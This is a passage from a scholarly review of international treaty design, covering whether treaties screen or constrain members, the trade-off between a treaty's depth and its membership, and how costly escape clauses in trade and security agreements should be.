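Researchers can look for a treaty's own effect by comparing similar states that did and did not accept it. Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty has been the main test case. A member that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions with foreigners. The IMF does not directly reward members for accepting or punish them for declining. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted it were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than those that had not. She argued that acceptance put a government's reputation at stake.

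von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signing. The IMF usually urges members to accept the article only after they have removed most of their restrictions. Signing may therefore identify governments that had already changed their policies.

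Some reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, are hard to observe. Von Stein used a statistical model that allowed such hidden causes to affect both the decision to sign and later behaviour. She estimated that selection accounted for 31 to 95 percent of the effect that the standard method attributed to the treaty. Signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in a country's first year without them, and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because becoming a signatory takes effort that uncommitted governments avoid.

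Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that means to comply may still face an unforeseen crisis, and try harder to keep its promise because it has signed. They added that changes before signing may also be an effect of the treaty, if governments are preparing to meet its terms. Von Stein had anticipated this point, noting that countries restricted payments more often in later years than in the year they signed, which is odd for governments trying to build a reputation.

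Simmons and Hopkins also found technical faults in von Stein's model, including a variable that almost perfectly predicted which countries had signed and so made the estimates unreliable. When they removed only her correction for selection, the treaty's estimated effect in the first year rose from 9.8 to only 13.7 percentage points. Most of the gap between her results and Simmons's came from other choices, especially how each accounted for the time since a country last imposed restrictions.

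They then matched countries that signed with non-signers that had similar records of restrictions, economic conditions and openness to foreign capital. They could match between 42 and 47 of the 66 cases of signing. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

That range includes both a trivial effect and a very large one, and matching cannot remove unmeasured differences. Still, both sides found that a promise relying mainly on reputation constrained states somewhat, at least briefly. This counts against the view that treaties merely record what states would have done anyway. It is weaker evidence about arms control, where a state may gain far more by cheating.

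If treaties also screen their members, stricter ones should keep more states out. Downs and colleagues suggested that this might sometimes be worthwhile, because a smaller group without the likely violators could set and enforce deeper rules. They said they did not know whether states must choose between depth and wide membership.

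## Whether deeper treaties attract fewer members

Two years after leaving that question open, Downs and colleagues argued that treaties with few founding members tend to become deeper than treaties that start with many. Their argument reflects a common belief that deeper treaties, which demand more of their members, attract fewer of them, other things being equal.

A deep treaty may end up with fewer parties than a shallow one, or it may lose only a handful of states that account for much of the activity it regulates. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements*, notes that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect with only 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 percent of the world's consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. A deep treaty may also attract the same states as a shallow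 one, but more slowly. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff*, a study of the GATT and the WTO, raises the reverse possibility that a treaty may become less able to promote cooperation among its members as it gains more of them.

### Barrett's stable coalitions

The economist Scott Barrett built the best-known model of why a demanding treaty may stay small. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) starts from the fact that no outside authority can enforce a treaty, so members must find it in their own interest to join and stay. *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett 1995) explains the model more simply for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization.

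Suppose that N identical countries pollute the same sea. If a country cuts its pollution by q, and all the countries together cut theirs by Q, its net benefit is

wQ − cq²/2.

The first term is what the country gains from everyone's cuts, including those of countries outside the treaty. The second is the cost of its own cut, which rises faster as the cut deepens. A country that considers only itself cuts by w/c. The members of a treaty choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, so each of k members cuts k times as much. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

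The table gives Barrett's results for ten countries, with w set at 10 and c at 0.25.

| Members | Cut by each member | Cut by each outsider | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Total net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 40 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 40 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
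| 10 | 400 | – | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country loses nothing by joining a treaty of two, because it gets 4,600 either way. A fourth would get 5,600 inside the treaty but 6,200 outside, so it stays out. The treaty therefore stops at three members and achieves about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation. All ten countries would be much better off in a treaty of ten, but any one of them could then get 32,600 by leaving instead of 20,000 by staying.

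When a country leaves, the remaining members cut less, which punishes it. But they reduce their cuts only as far as suits them. When many countries share the problem, losing one makes little difference to the others, so their response is too mild to deter a country from leaving.

With this formula the stable number is three, however large the gains from cooperation. Barrett also tried a formula in which further cuts bring less and less benefit. The stable treaty could then include anything from no countries to all of them, depending on the costs and benefits. But when there were many countries in the model, most of them joined only if full cooperation would achieve little more than the countries would achieve by acting separately.

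The result depends on the assumption that members always pursue the deepest cuts that benefit them as a group. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* drops this assumption and lets members cooperate only partially. Membership can then grow large over time, even from a small start, although broad, shallow agreements don't last as long as narrow, deep ones.

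In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett proposed that countries first require everyone to take part, then choose the most ambitious terms that full participation allows. He argued that this "broad but shallow" treaty will often leave countries better off than a "narrow but deep" one.

The ten countries in the table can illustrate why. If all ten agree to cut by 70, well below the 120 that each member of the three-country treaty cuts, the total net benefit is 63,875, compared with 57,200 for the smaller treaty. Each country would also gain little by cheating. A country that went back to cutting by 40 while the other nine kept their promises would gain only 112.5, compared with 16,200 if everyone had promised to cut by 400. Smaller promised cuts can therefore be enforced with milder threats, as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues. But Barrett had to weaken the usual assumption about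 how rationally countries behave to get his result, so the case for consensus treaties depends on whether real governments would behave as he assumes.

### Different obligations for different states

Downs and colleagues prefer starting with few members for a different reason. In their model, members vote on a single limit that applies to all of them, so each reluctant state that joins loosens the limit for everyone. For example, eleven states could be ranked from the one that wants the strictest limit on pollution to the one that wants the loosest. If all eleven join and decide by simple majority, they will adopt the limit that the sixth state prefers. If only the first five join, they will adopt the third state's much stricter limit.

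Gilligan argues that this trade-off exists only because the model gives every member the same limit. If two states are willing to cut their pollution sharply, they gain nothing by relaxing their own limits to attract a reluctant third. The third state wants to pollute more itself but still wants the other two to pollute less, so it can join with a looser limit of its own.

In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a list of members and a separate limit for each. If any invited state refuses, bargaining continues without a treaty, perhaps with a different proposer. In an example with five states, four would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth, more reluctant state would emit 2.

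| | No treaty | Treaty without the reluctant state | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing state | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| **Total pollution** | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

The reluctant state cuts its pollution by only a third, while three of its partners cut theirs by almost 90 percent. Those three accept these terms because they benefit so much from the reluctant state's cut. The proposer takes part of the gain by polluting slightly more than it would in the smaller treaty, but total pollution still falls.

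The weakness in this argument is the rule that one refusal blocks the treaty. By Gilligan's own figures, the reluctant state would be better off if the other four made a treaty without it, so it joins only because its refusal would stop them. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. The rule removes the free riding that keeps Barrett's coalitions small, so the two models do not contradict each other. Gilligan shows that keen states need not lower their own ambitions to admit a reluctant one, but that state may still decline even a generous invitation for the reasons Barrett gives.

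Negotiators can imitate Gilligan's rule by making a treaty take effect only after certain states ratify it. The Kyoto Protocol had such a rule, and Russia used it to win a larger forest allowance. Separate terms also take longer to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, describe a choice between two kinds of waste. A uniform treaty offers every state the same inducements, however hard compliance is for it, while tailored agreements multiply the negotiation required. Some obligations are also hard to tailor. Gilligan's example is the European single currency, whose members must share one monetary policy. A complete ban on a weapon leaves similarly little room for individual limits.

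### Evidence from environmental treaties

Environmental treaties are convenient for testing the trade-off because so many of them are open to every state. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation*, counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. They recorded whether each text had certain features, then estimated how each feature was related to the number of ratifications, allowing for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

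| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | 6% more (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | 6% more (not statistically significant) |
| Dispute settlement | 29% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |
| Assistance for all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |

On these figures, countries avoid specific targets but not procedures for checking and enforcing them. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators do not always have to weaken a treaty to attract members. The main results held when they split countries by population, by income, and into democracies and autocracies.

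The finding on enforcement is of limited use because Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had any enforcement provision. They tried finer categories, but these proved unreliable. Their example of a treaty with enforcement is the Kyoto Protocol, which qualifies because it has a Subsidiary Body for Implementation, a committee that reviews how members carry out their commitments. A treaty could therefore count as enforced even if breaking it had no serious consequences. They admit that many of the provisions may be nominal, in which case states had no reason to fear them.

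Negotiators are most likely to offer money to developing countries when they already want a treaty with nearly worldwide membership, so some of the 648 percent figure for assistance probably reflects that aim rather than the effect of the money. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) formally model the general problem, with the same states' choices determining both an agreement's membership and its depth. If treaties come about this way, negotiators cannot use a correlation between a clause and the number of members to predict what would happen if the clause were removed.

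The most serious difficulty is that states may never write the treaties that would have driven members away, a selection effect that Downs and colleagues described. Bernauer and colleagues reply that if negotiators filtered out everything unacceptable, all treaties should attract similar numbers of members, but the treaties in their data have anywhere from 1 to 180. This shows only that the filter is imperfect. They accept that the hardest problems may never reach a treaty, and that they have probably underestimated how much specific targets, and perhaps enforcement, deter states from joining.

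### A conflicting result

Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, found stronger support for the trade-off, although both had worked on the earlier study and used its data. They followed 162 countries and 220 treaties from 1950 to 2000 and recorded whether each country ratified each treaty it had not yet joined in a given year. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement, and dispute settlement. Hard treaties had about 24 percent lower odds of ratification in any given year.

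Ratification occurs in fewer than 1 percent of the yearly observations in these data, so the absolute difference in a single year is only about 0.1 percentage points, but it adds up over time. A country with a constant 1 percent chance each year of ratifying a soft treaty would have about an 18 percent chance of doing so within 20 years, compared with about 14 percent for a hard treaty.

Countries were also less likely to ratify a treaty if their constitutions required more than a simple majority of legislators to approve it. The estimated chance of ratification was more than twice as high for a soft treaty under a simple-majority rule as for a hard treaty under a supermajority rule.

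The two studies measured different outcomes. A treaty that states ratify slowly will do badly in a yearly comparison but may look normal in a final count if the latecomers catch up. The studies also treated treaty features differently. Spilker and Koubi combined specific targets, which deterred states in the earlier study, with dispute settlement, which attracted them, and enforcement, which made no clear difference. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea counts as hard because it has specific targets and dispute settlement, although Spilker and Koubi recorded no combined monitoring and enforcement in it. They got the same result when they required only one of the features and when they required all three, and inferred that any one is enough to deter states. But specific targets count towards a "hard" classification under the looser definitions and are required under the strictest, so targets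 alone could explain the whole effect.

*Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a later study by Koubi, Mohrenberg and Bernauer, helps to decide between these explanations. It also tracked ratification year by year, for 154 countries and 178 treaties from 1950 to 2011, but measured each treaty feature separately. Numerical obligations made ratification less likely. Dispute settlement and assistance made it more likely, and so did monitoring and enforcement, which the researchers had expected to deter states. With the features separate, the yearly method gives much the same results as the final count, so the disagreement probably comes more from the combined measure than from the timing. However, the samples differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the measure.

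Koubi and colleagues suggest that countries may welcome enforcement because it makes cooperation more credible. But enforcement and membership could also be positively correlated if negotiators add enforcement mainly to treaties that states already like.

Which states join hard treaties is a separate question from how many join. *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design* (Böhmelt and Butkutė, 2017) used Bernauer and colleagues' data and found that treaties with a larger share of democratic members were less likely to be hard. Böhmelt and Butkutė argue that elected leaders avoid strict commitments because voters may punish them for a breach. The pattern could also arise if democracies join as often as other states but insist on softer terms before joining.

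In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the first trade agreement among a group of states faces a trade-off between depth and number of members, because larger groups have more varied preferences. They expect the trade-off to disappear in the agreements that follow.

### Laboratory games about joining

Experimenters can avoid the selection effect by assigning the rules themselves. In a typical game, each player has some money and can keep it or contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Players may first form a coalition whose members accept a common contribution rule, while non-members choose freely how much to contribute.

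Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested several rules for setting how much coalition members must contribute. When members had to contribute the amount that was best for the coalition as a whole, only a few players joined, much as Barrett's model predicts, and the group did little better than with purely voluntary contributions. Asking less of members did not attract more of them, which is some evidence against the idea that shallow terms bring in more states. But when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound them all, coalitions became significantly larger and contributions rose. The players seem to have cared about controlling what the coalition could demand of them, as well as how much it demanded.

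Upadhyay (2025) reports a game in which players differed in how much they cared about the worst-off player. Letting players form coalitions before contributing raised contributions because it sorted them by their preferences. This supports the case for letting keen states begin together, although the players in this game differed only in how generous they were.

Another possible remedy is to penalize countries for staying out, for instance by withholding trade, as the ozone treaty did. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, studied this idea with a simple theory and an experiment. Some players decided separately whether to make trade depend on contributions to a public good, while others decided through a binding agreement. According to the theory, players who decide separately face, at best, a coordination problem, because they would do well if they all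 made the link but cannot count on one another to do so.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance. He warns that trade restrictions strong enough to do this may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommends separate but linked agreements for individual gases.

Students playing for a few euros do not represent governments well, and a laboratory coalition does not need a legislature to approve its terms. The games are therefore better evidence about the incentives to join than about how many states a real treaty would lose.

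### Whether the findings apply to security treaties

Spilker and Koubi doubt that their results carry over to treaties whose members can punish one another in kind. A country gains little by threatening to pollute more if its neighbour does, so an environmental treaty relies heavily on written provisions for monitoring and enforcement. A state that has limited its weapons, however, can threaten to rearm. This threat works best between two rivals, because in a treaty with many members, rearming to punish one of them threatens the rest too. Gilligan points out that a state has only one stockpile of biological weapons, and cannot keep a large one against a cheater and a small one against everybody else.

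The absence of one state can also do far more damage to a security treaty than to a pollution treaty. In Barrett's example, three countries that cut pollution gain from their treaty even though seven others stay out. In the earlier weapons example, a state that holds back alone does worse than if both states built, so a treaty without its rival is worse for it than no treaty. A count of ratifications does not reflect this difference, because it gives a nuclear power the same weight as a small island state. Some security treaties can still do without major powers, and many states accepted the 1997 ban on landmines although several of the largest military powers did not. But when members fear one particular rival, the participation of many other states does little to reassure them.

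A state in this position has less to gain from free riding, because its rivals will not restrain themselves if it refuses to join. Its situation resembles the one under Gilligan's rule, where one refusal blocks the treaty, so it may be easier to bring in than a polluter. But it can also demand concessions in return for joining, and it will probably try to weaken the penalties during the negotiations and then ratify what is left. Researchers who compared the final text with the list of members would see full participation and no sign of a trade-off. Bernauer and colleagues concede that the dilemma may well operate earlier, while states are setting the agenda and bargaining over terms.

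## Escape clauses and what it should cost to use them

A government that fears a treaty's penalties can ask negotiators to weaken them, or to add an escape clause for hard times that leaves the penalties for cheating in place. But a government can claim hardship when it is not suffering any, so negotiators have to decide whether a state should give something up to use the clause, prove that it needs to, or judge for itself.

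Most research on this choice concerns trade, where escape clauses are common and researchers can count how often governments use them. A 1942 agreement between the United States and Mexico allowed either country to withdraw a tariff concession that led to an unforeseen and damaging rise in imports. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) recounts that in 1945 Congress pressed President Truman to include an escape clause in every future trade agreement. Very similar wording became Article XIX of the GATT, which let a member raise a tariff above its promised level if imports were causing "serious injury" to one of its industries. Exporting countries could then demand compensation, such as a lower tariff on something else, and retaliate if they did not get it.

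### A model of paid escape

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, ask when two governments would agree to such a clause and how costly they would make using it. In their model, each government sets a tariff every period, weighing the interests of consumers, who want low prices, against those of a domestic firm that wants protection. The firm's political influence changes at random, for instance because of a recession or a new technology. Each government knows how much pressure it faces now, but not how much the other faces or what either will face later.

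As in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Let B be what a government would gain in the current period by breaking its promise, an amount that rises with political pressure. Without an escape clause, the governments can keep tariffs low by threatening to end cooperation for good after any breach. This threat prevents every breach only if the largest possible B is smaller than what a cheater would later lose. If a shock can push B above that loss, however rarely, it will eventually end an agreement that both governments would have liked to keep.

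An escape clause changes the sequence as follows.

1. Before trade begins, the governments agree on an escape cost, k.
2. In each period, each government learns how much pressure it faces, and so how large B is.
3. If B is smaller than k, the government keeps its promise. If B is larger, it openly raises its tariff and pays k.
4. The other government sees that it has paid and does not retaliate. In the next period, both can return to low tariffs.
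5. If a government raises its tariff without paying, cooperation ends permanently.

A government pays the cost k of using the escape clause voluntarily, because future cooperation is worth more to it than k. This holds up to a ceiling that Rosendorff and Milner call K, at which the government would be equally willing to pay or to abandon the agreement. If k is above K, the first severe shock ends cooperation, as if there were no escape clause. The governments therefore choose the cost that gives them the highest expected benefit, or K if K is lower.

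In this arrangement, an international organisation only confirms that a government has paid and tells the other governments. In the model, the injured country does not receive the payment, but it tolerates the suspension because it may need the clause itself one day.

Rosendorff and Milner assume that the two countries are identical, so the countries agree easily on k, the cost of using the escape clause. They expect bargaining to be harder between countries that differ. A government that can withstand pressure from its industries would want a high cost, and one that special interests can easily capture would want a low one.

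### A worked example

An invented example shows how an escape cost can be too low or too high. Suppose a state gets 0 from staying outside a treaty. If it joins and complies, it gets 4 in an ordinary period but −26 in a bad one, when compliance would ruin an important industry. Four periods in five are ordinary. If the state had to comply every time, its average payoff would be 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 26 = −2, so it would stay out.

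If the treaty adds an escape clause with a cost of 6, the state suspends its obligation in a bad period, which brings its payoff back to 0 before the cost is subtracted. Its average payoff rises to 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2, so it joins. The other members get its compliance four-fifths of the time instead of never.

Suppose also that the state would gain an extra 3 by breaking the rule in an ordinary period. If escape costs less than 3, the state will use the clause in every period. If its partners do the same, nobody complies and the benefits of membership disappear.

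A high cost causes a different problem. In a bad period, the state can pay k and remain a member, or quit and get 0 from then on. Its average payoff as a member is 3.2 − 0.2k. If δ, the weight the state gives to the next period, is 0.9, paying and remaining is worth

−k + 0.9 × (3.2 − 0.2k)/(1 − 0.9) = 28.8 − 2.8k.

This is positive only if k is below about 10.3.

| Escape cost | In an ordinary period | In a bad period |
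|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Suspends the obligation and pays | Suspends the obligation and pays |
| Between 3 and about 10.3 | Complies | Suspends the obligation and pays |
| Above about 10.3 | Complies | Quits |

The state would never pay a cost of 12, even though that looks stricter than a cost of 6. It would comply for four periods on average and then leave the treaty.

The range of workable costs also depends on how much the state cares about the future. If δ is only 0.5, no cost works, because the state will quit at any cost above about 2.7 and use the clause constantly at any cost below 3. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that an escape clause can sustain cooperation however little governments value the future, but they count a paid suspension as cooperation. An agreement among impatient governments could survive in this sense while restraining hardly any of them.

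An escape clause can also make a severe penalty for cheating more acceptable. If inspectors catch secret cheating one time in twenty, as in the earlier example, a state in a bad period would rather cheat than pay 6 to use the clause, unless the penalty for cheating were above 120. A state that always used the clause honestly would never face that penalty unless inspectors wrongly accused it. But the penalty won't deter cheating if a state that is caught can leave the treaty without paying.

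### Whether governments respond to the cost

The record of the GATT broadly fits the prediction that governments more often use escapes that require them to give up less. According to Rosendorff and Milner, members invoked Article XIX 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping duties, which require no compensation, more than two thousand times after 1970. These duties are extra tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell below what the importing country considers a fair price. Importing countries also pressed exporters to accept "voluntary" limits on their sales. The exporters sold less but could charge higher prices, which was a hidden form of compensation.

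The comparison does not isolate the effect of cost, because Article XIX also required the strictest proof of injury. Between 1975 and 1990, American petitioners brought 92 cases under the matching US law, and only 13 industries won protection. Other researchers thought firms turned to antidumping because they were more likely to win those cases. Rosendorff and Milner reply that governments rejected escape-clause petitions because granting them would have meant compensating exporters or facing retaliation. Both explanations are plausible, and the case counts are consistent with both.

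In the trade talks that created the WTO, governments tried to encourage one another to return to using the escape clause. They banned voluntary export limits and ruled out retaliation during the first three years of the clause's use. But *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements*, a later commentary, concludes that the clause has not been an effective outlet for protectionist pressure. WTO adjudicators overturned many of the measures that governments took under it, and antidumping rules remained less demanding. Protection from early retaliation does little for a government that expects to lose a dispute over whether it may use the clause at all.

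European monetary cooperation may illustrate the opposite danger. Members of the Exchange Rate Mechanism promised to keep their currencies within set bands but could negotiate new bands. As they moved towards monetary union, they became less willing to allow such changes. Rosendorff and Milner attribute Britain and Italy's departure from the system in 1992 partly to this growing rigidity.

### Proving need instead of paying

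The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc argued in 2009 that trade negotiators had largely abandoned compensation as a way to prevent abuse of escape clauses, and instead required governments to show that their circumstances were exceptional. If this requirement prevents abuse, a state in real difficulty can get relief without having to compensate its trading partners at the same time.

But outsiders often cannot tell whether a government's difficulty is real. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, model an agreement with a low tariff limit for normal times and a higher limit for exceptional times. In their model, only the government knows how much political pressure it faces. If it loses nothing by using the higher limit, it can always claim that times are exceptional, so the lower limit has no effect and the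 escape clause is worthless.

In the model, a government that truthfully claims to be under pressure should still get some relief. Suppose a good sells for 0.57 under free trade. If the importing government gives its import-competing firms no special weight, the best tariff for the two governments together is zero, although it would choose 0.05 on its own. If it values those firms' profits one and a half times as much as other interests, the best joint tariff is about 0.105, and it would choose 0.125. Its partners should therefore want to allow a higher tariff when pressure is high, but they cannot take its word for how much pressure it faces, because it always wants a higher tariff than they should allow.

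Bagwell and Staiger show that several deterrents to using an escape clause can make governments more honest. A government that uses the clause could have to compensate its trading partner or lose access to the clause for a while. It could also have to charge exactly the higher tariff, which deters a government that faces little pressure and would prefer a lower one. The WTO relaxed its demand for compensation, but it still discourages use of the clause by requiring a member that has protected an industry to wait as long as the protection lasted before protecting it again.

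In the worked example, making a state wait one period before using the clause again would be just enough to deter its use in ordinary periods, even with no payment. A state that used the clause in an ordinary period would gain 3 but lose protection against a bad next period, worth about 3.4. However, two bad periods in a row would drive the state out of the treaty.

Beshkar and Bond assume instead that a government can prove its need, but only through a costly investigation. They use this assumption to explain an unusual feature of the WTO. Members promise not to raise tariffs above a cap, and many set their tariffs well below it. A member can raise a tariff as far as the cap without giving a reason, but to go further, it must investigate and show that imports are injuring an industry.

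In data from 106 members, tariffs were below the cap for 54 percent of products, but those products made up only 22 percent of imports. Products with tariffs exactly at the cap made up 65 percent. Beshkar and Bond attribute the difference to the harm a tariff does to other countries. A large importer can push down the world price of a good by taxing it, so foreign sellers bear part of the cost. The importer's trading partners therefore have good reason to insist on a low cap and on proof of need before it is exceeded. A small importer's tariffs do little harm, so investigating its reasons for raising them would cost more than it was worth. As this theory predicts, caps tend to be lower, and governments use the escape clause more often, in sectors where the importing country has more power over prices.

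Other trade data suggest that governments use room below a tariff cap as a substitute for escape clauses that let them exceed it. Kuenzel (2019) found that products with tariffs at the cap were nearly five times as likely to face a new investigation in the following year as products with more than 40 percentage points to spare. Jakubik and Piermartini (2019), in *How WTO Commitments Tame Uncertainty*, found that members with less room raised tariffs on their own authority less often, but used measures such as antidumping more often.

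Suppose that the state in the worked example no longer pays 6 to escape, but must prove that it is in a bad period, through a review that costs it 2. If reviewers always recognise a bad period, the state's average payoff rises from 2 to 2.8. A successful false claim would gain it 3, so the cost of the review deters false claims as long as reviewers accept fewer than two-thirds of them. But if reviewers wrongly rejected a genuine claim, the state would quit, because compliance would cost it 26 and its future benefits from the treaty are worth only about 25.

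Requiring proof therefore works best when outsiders can observe the hardship, such as a surge in imports that shows up in customs records. Requiring payment works better when only the government knows how serious its problem is. A powerful state may also prefer to pay because it then doesn't need a tribunal's permission. But a fixed payment restrains rich states less than poor ones, so members may have to adjust the amount to each state's means.

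### Security exceptions that states judge for themselves

Some escape clauses appear to require neither payment nor proof. Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including "war or other emergency in international relations". According to *The national security exception at the WTO*, the text covers when members may use the exception but not how. It sets no limit on how long a measure may last.

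Governments disagree about who decides whether an emergency exists. Lawyers call an exception "self-judging" if each member decides for itself. A WTO panel, a small group of experts appointed to hear a dispute, first ruled on the question in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods. Inside Trade's *Latest WTO panel report gives U.S. little window for win on 232* reported that the panel rejected Russia's argument, which the United States supported, that the exception was self-judging. Russia still won because the panel agreed that the conflict with Ukraine was an emergency.

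By then the United States was defending its own tariffs, extra duties of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium that it had imposed in 2018, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each filed a complaint. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*, the American government's argument in Norway's case, interprets Article XXI as a right to take the action that a member itself considers necessary.

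In December 2022 the panels ruled against the United States. The duties broke its promises on tariffs and on equal treatment of trading partners, and WTO (2022), the panel's conclusions in China's case, found no war or emergency that would excuse them. Kobayashi, in *United States – Section 232 Steel and Aluminium Measures*, a study for Japan's trade ministry, explains that the panel expected an emergency to be at least comparable to war in gravity, and the measures had to be linked to it in time. The United States had pointed to a worldwide glut of steelmaking capacity, and *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022), a trade lawyers' blog post, asks whether it might have done better by naming a different emergency.

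The American lawyers barely tried to prove an emergency until late in the case. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) describes how they kept claiming that the exception was self-judging, but argued in their closing statements that an emergency existed anyway. The other side objected to the timing. The United States may have waited because offering proof implies that someone else may judge the claim.

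The panels recommended that the United States bring its tariffs into line with the rules, but it appealed. The WTO's appeals body could no longer hear cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges, so the rulings had no binding effect. The panels were willing to test a security claim but could not make a powerful member accept the result.

The United States also favoured a remedy that resembles Rosendorff and Milner's escape cost. It argued that countries harmed by a security measure should be able to bring only a "non-violation" claim, which is a complaint that a lawful measure has taken away a benefit they reasonably expected. If the claim succeeds, the member can keep the measure but may have to offer compensation. This could be a workable compromise for governments that will not let a tribunal review their security decisions. If the compensation were small or slow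 to arrive, however, it would not deter governments from using the exception constantly.

### Whether escape clauses bring members or depth

The models imply that an escape clause should persuade more states to join a treaty and accept deeper commitments. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested this idea with antidumping, which they consider the WTO's main source of flexibility. A country needs suitable domestic procedures before it can impose antidumping duties, so the researchers could compare countries with and without such procedures.

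Simply comparing countries with and without antidumping procedures would be misleading, because a country might adopt the procedures as a result of joining the WTO. Kucik and Reinhardt found that countries joining the WTO were more likely to adopt them. After correcting for this reverse influence, they still found that countries with the procedures were significantly more likely to join, accept tighter tariff caps, and charge lower tariffs. This is the best evidence that flexibility itself promotes cooperation. However, such corrections usually require a factor that affects whether a country adopts the procedures but does not otherwise affect its trade policy, and these factors are rare.

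Moore and Zanardi (2009), in *Does antidumping use contribute to trade liberalization in developing countries?*, found no support for the claim by supporters of antidumping that it is a "safety valve" that helps governments continue to cut tariffs by relieving political pressure. They studied 23 developing countries between 1988 and 2004. Their result is less favourable than that of the study above, but the two do not directly conflict, since that study examined whether countries had an escape available and Moore and Zanardi examined whether they used it. A clause may reassure a government before it signs without making it more willing to open its markets afterwards.

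Trade agreements between smaller groups of countries give researchers many more treaties to compare. Johns (2014), in *Depth versus rigidity in the design of international trade agreements*, argues from a formal model that deep agreements should be flexible and shallow ones rigid, if both offer the same benefits from freer trade. In the model, demanding more of members and making the terms more rigid each make an agreement less stable, so an agreement that did both would be especially fragile.

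Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015), in *The politics of trade agreement design*, studied 587 agreements signed between 1945 and 2009 and found, as predicted, that deeper agreements tended to be more flexible. They measured depth by counting up to 48 provisions on subjects such as services, investment and patents, and flexibility by counting four kinds of escape, including antidumping duties and a general escape clause. The deepest agreements were an estimated 63 percentage points more likely than the shallowest to include all four.

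The link was weaker among democracies, which included many escapes even in shallow agreements. Baccini and colleagues suggest that elected leaders rely on less visible forms of protection because voters punish them for openly raising tariffs. Negotiators also attached conditions to the escapes, and the researchers call these conditions "flexibility strings". For example, an agreement might allow emergency protection only during the first years of tariff cuts. Agreements with all four escapes were far more likely to have such conditions than agreements with none.

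One weakness of this study is that both measures count clauses, so a long and detailed treaty will tend to score high on both depth and flexibility. The result held when Baccini and colleagues removed the 147 agreements with a depth score of zero, which makes it less likely that length and detail explain the result but does not rule it out. The depth score also leaves out the size of the tariff cuts.

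The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Governments may accept deep commitments because they have an escape, or they may decide on deep commitments first, after which threatened industries lobby for escapes. Baccini and colleagues think the second sequence is more common in the agreements they studied, because governments usually announce how ambitious a deal will be long before they negotiate the details. They did not test this. If they are right, adding an escape clause to a shallow treaty will not make it deeper, although refusing one might still cause a deep treaty to fail.

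Koremenos's random sample covers treaties on several subjects besides trade. According to *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff used the sample in 2015 and found that agreements with deeper terms tended to have more members at the start. Many scholars expect deeper agreements to have fewer members. Flexibility could explain how deep treaties avoid losing members, but the correlation does not show that this is the reason.

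Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2016) also examined whether flexible agreements increase trade more. *Does Institutional Design Matter?* compared trade between pairs of countries with different kinds of agreement. Unrestricted escape clauses reduced the gain in trade. Agreements with some restrictions on escape increased trade more than agreements that allowed no escape, but too many restrictions made them less effective. Most agreements had fewer restrictions than would have been best for trade. This supports Rosendorff and Milner's argument for a moderate cost of using escape clauses, although governments that intend to trade more may also write more careful clauses.

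### Why arms treaties rarely have escape clauses

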